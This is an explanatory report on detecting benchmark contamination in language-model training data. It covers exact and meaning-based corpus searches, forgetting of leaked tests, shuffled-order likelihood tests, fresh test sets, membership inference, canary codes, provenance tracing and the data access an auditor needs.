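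Searching for shorter runs of matching tokens catches more overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search that starts from any match of 8 tokens and extends it. The program scores the question, answer and accompanying passage separately, so a page that copies only the question gets a lower score than one that copies everything. The developers found little contamination but acknowledge that the search misses paraphrases and translations. They removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so someone who tests the models on another benchmark can't assume that the corpus is free of it.

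Outsiders can run such searches on open corpora. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 46 terabytes of web text, including DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl releases. The index is 44 percent the size of the text and took 50 days to build on one machine. For each test item, they calculated the share of its 50-character stretches that appear in the corpus. They count an item as clean if that share is below 20 percent and dirty if it is 80 percent or more.

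Twelve of the 24 benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer. The highest rate was 40 percent, for a reading test called SQuAD, but for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passages instead of the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match shows that a model could have been trained on the article, but doesn't show that the questions were in its training data.

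*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports much lower rates. In samples from four corpora, nine of 12 benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3 percent of their items. But each sample had at most a million documents, and a full corpus is more likely to contain any given question.

### Reworded questions

A program has to compare meanings to find paraphrases of test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, in this way. An embedding model picked out the items closest in meaning to each test question from 260 gigabytes of training text, which included all of the post-training data but only 1 percent of the pretraining data. A language model then judged whether each close match was a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it would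 be enough to solve the test question.

They found at least one such duplicate for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters removed very few of the duplicate pairs:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 13-word runs | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Matching 50-character stretches | 6.52% | 0.27% |
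| Olmo 3's own filters | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This definition of contamination is broad, though. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is ordinary code that does the same thing. A student who had practised this standard exercise wouldn't be accused of cheating. At this level of similarity, contamination is hard to distinguish from learning the subject.

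Spiesberger and colleagues tried to separate the two by fine-tuning models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The 10,000 training examples included four reworded versions of each of these 125 questions. After ten passes through the training data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test than the same models trained without the reworded questions. In a related experiment, training on duplicates raised Olmo 3's MuSR score by about 20 points but didn't improve its score on a different set of mysteries. This suggests that the model learned the style of the test more than how to reason, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the second set.

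The pattern didn't hold everywhere. Reworded logic puzzles barely helped on a puzzle test called ZebraLogic, and reworded MBPP exercises also raised the score on a separate programming test from 55 to 67 percent, which looks like useful learning. For the MuSR experiment, the team based the dose on the rate of duplicates for MBPP, because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR at all. The experiment therefore shows what such a dose could do, but it doesn't show that published MuSR scores are too high.

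The search also found that one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test word for word, even though Ai2 had filtered its data and reported results on that test. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because Ai2 had made its data public, so it doesn't show that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models.

Searching by meaning takes a lot of computation. The embedding step took two days on eight H100 chips. At the same speed, embedding the roughly 100 terabytes of text in Marin's starting corpus would take about 150,000 chip-hours, which a large developer could afford but most outside auditors couldn't. A multilingual embedding model could in principle find translated questions the same way.

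### How long does a model remember a leaked test?

Finding a test question in the corpus doesn't prove that it changed the score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into training data a known number of times. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, correctly answered 52 percent of the held-back questions, 68 percent of those inserted four times, and 95 percent of those inserted 144 times.

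The effect of contamination faded as training continued. In one small model, questions repeated up to 144 times gave no measurable advantage after the model had trained on another five times the usual amount of new text. The team then inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87 percent of that gain disappeared within the next 13 percent of the remaining training. Full forgetting required new text; when the team kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, some of the memory persisted.

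Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The direct contribution of an example from step $t_1$ has shrunk by step $t_2$ to a fraction

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

of its original size, where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, for example, each step removes one part in 100,000, and after 500,000 steps less than 1 percent is left. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. By this reasoning, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data by the end. No one has tested that estimate by planting questions in a model of that size, and the team warns that unusual strings or private details may fade differently.

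*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which the model has to write out a full solution. The team added between one and 3,162 copies of the set to the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. With up to about ten copies, the models solved almost nothing. Near 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, so these models had only memorised the text. Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on questions they hadn't seen, but those models were over 20 times larger and were fine-tuned on worked reasoning.

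A single copy of MATH lowered the models' loss on the test solutions well before it changed their scores. A leak too small to affect accuracy could therefore mislead a builder who compares corpora by loss on benchmark text. Proxy runs are also short, so a model has little time to forget leaked text, though a short run may never reach that text. Leaks late in training are the bigger worry for the final model, so an auditor with limited time should start with the midtraining and post-training data.

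### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

An outsider without the corpus can still look for signs of contamination in the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Benchmark creators usually publish their questions in one file, in an arbitrary order. A model trained on that file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, whereas without that training the order should make no systematic difference. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test based on this comparison.

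The auditor joins the questions in their published order, records the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and repeats this for $m$ random shuffles. If $k$ shuffles get a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

Suppose the auditor tries 99 shuffles and two of them score higher than the published order. Then $p=3/100=0.03$. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would rank in the top three only 3 percent of the time.

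This version needs about a million shuffles to reach a p-value of one in a million. A faster version cuts the benchmark into $r$ pieces and shuffles the questions within each piece. For every piece, the auditor subtracts the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. If these differences have mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar{s}}{\sigma_s/\sqrt{r}}.$$

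With 50 pieces, a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, $t$ is about 2.1 and the p-value is about 0.02. If the mean were 2, the p-value would be far below one in a million.

Oren and colleagues checked the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training data they had deliberately contaminated. The method detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. Detection became reliable at around four copies. On four public models, the only clear signal was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a science test. The team ran about 30 such comparisons, so there was about a 3 percent chance of getting at least one result that low by chance.

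*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several of them in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. These results depend on the published order being arbitrary. If a file is sorted by topic or numbered in sequence, a model can assign it a higher probability than a shuffled copy even if it has never seen the file.

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the test detects a benchmark only if it entered the corpus as a file. It can't detect paraphrases, questions stored in another format, or questions that reached the corpus one at a time. A dishonest developer could defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for text the auditor chooses, which many commercial services don't provide.

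### Writing new questions

If an auditor can see only a model's answers, they can write a new test of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the new problems without help from any language model, and reviewers solved each one independently. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 problems drafted.

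The comparison is fair only if the tests are equally hard, so the team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new test, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points between tests of this size, so small gaps mean little.

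Fresh questions can measure how inflated a score is, but a gap doesn't prove that the corpus contained the test. Models that gave GSM8k's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. A developer can also overfit to a benchmark by collecting very similar data or keeping the version of a model that scores best. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the corpus is clean, either. Mistral's largest model had no gap although its smaller ones did, and the researchers think that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it saw the old ones.

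New test questions also don't stay fresh, because an auditor has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. GSM1k kept its problems private at first and held back some extra ones in case of a leak.

### A benchmark that models could recite

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so.

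Success on faulty tasks also suggested contamination. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. A model could pass some of these only by using a function name that was missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it referred to the software's release notes in its reasoning. A few impossible questions with known answers could therefore serve as an easy contamination check.

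Recitation is strong evidence of contamination, but a model can benefit from a leaked test without being able to recite it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI also withdraws its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, this time because it estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, not because of contamination.

### Was a particular document used?

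An author or publisher usually wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular document, not a benchmark. Researchers test for this with membership inference, which relies on the fact that a model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference under very favorable conditions. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to 1 billion parameters, to learn how a model behaves with and without a given document. No outsider could train even a handful of reference models the size of a leading commercial model. Their measure of success was the chance that the test ranks a document from the training data above one that wasn't in it, where 0.5 is guessing. Under normal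 training conditions, the result never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Training on each document twice raised the figure for one small model from 0.62 to 0.74.

Earlier papers reported better results, around 0.8, but many of them compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones. A test can tell these two groups apart by their dates and topics without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

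*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) identifies a deeper problem. To convince a judge that a developer trained on their document, an author has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models trained without it. Measuring that error rate would require versions of the same model trained without the document, which the author can't produce.

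A publisher can avoid this problem by planning ahead. Suppose it adds a random nine-digit code to an article before putting it online. Later, it asks how probable the model finds that code compared with the other possible codes. If the developer never used the article, the real code is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the chance that it lands in the top $k$ of $M$ codes is at most

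$$\frac{k}{M}.$$

A code would rank in the top 1,000 out of a billion by chance at most once in a million times. A code that appears only once may have too little effect on the model to detect, so a publisher would probably do better to repeat the same one across many pages. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, work on a similar principle. Getting the model to reproduce a long passage is also convincing evidence, since that is very unlikely to happen by chance.

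None of these methods can show that a developer did not use a document. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes collecting evidence during training that could prove this, but the developer has to take part from the start.

### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

When a model's training corpus is open, a user can search it for the source of a suspicious answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automates this search for Ai2's OLMo models. It looks through 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training for the longest stretches of an answer that appear there word for word. It then keeps the most distinctive stretches and shows up to ten documents containing each, often with the original web address. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

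If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the tool can show pages that use the same words, and the developer can check whether they came from one website or many. But Liu and colleagues caution that a matching page didn't necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the mistake from pages that word it differently, which the tool doesn't show. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same weakness in code. Once someone renames the variables, the tool usually can't find the source of a snippet longer than about 15 tokens.

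### Can an audit vouch for a whole corpus?

Benchmark text is unusually easy to detect in a corpus because the auditor has a complete list of what to look for. Even so, standard filters miss most reworded questions. Nobody has a comparable list of false medical claims or planted backdoors, so a corpus can pass every contamination test and still contain many of both.

A contamination audit is more useful as a check on the developer's procedures. If a developer claims to have removed a benchmark and an auditor finds half of it in the data, other filters deserve a closer look too. For that, the auditor needs much more than the public summaries that disclosure laws require:

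- **The final training data.** This means the text from every stage, after filtering, with the number of times the model trained on each document and roughly when. A list of the original datasets isn't enough, because filtering and repetition change what the model learns from.
- **A way to search it.** The developer can keep the text on its own servers and run the auditor's searches there. Searches by meaning matter as much as searches for exact words.
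- **Known test cases.** Before training, the auditor can have the developer insert some harmless marked passages, both exact and reworded. The share that the search later finds shows how much weight to give a clean result.
- **Access to the model.** The ordering test requires probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. Earlier saved versions of the model would also show whether a leak had faded.

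The auditor must also know that the developer trained on the corpus being searched. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its data before training, which would reveal any later change to the files but wouldn't prove that the model trained on them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that tries to provide that proof. The developer commits to its data and finished model and supplies a mathematical proof that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can then request checks without seeing either. Proving how a developer trained a model still takes far more computation than proving how the model produced an answer. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, an auditor would for now have to rely on the developer's logs and on inspectors who can watch the training run.
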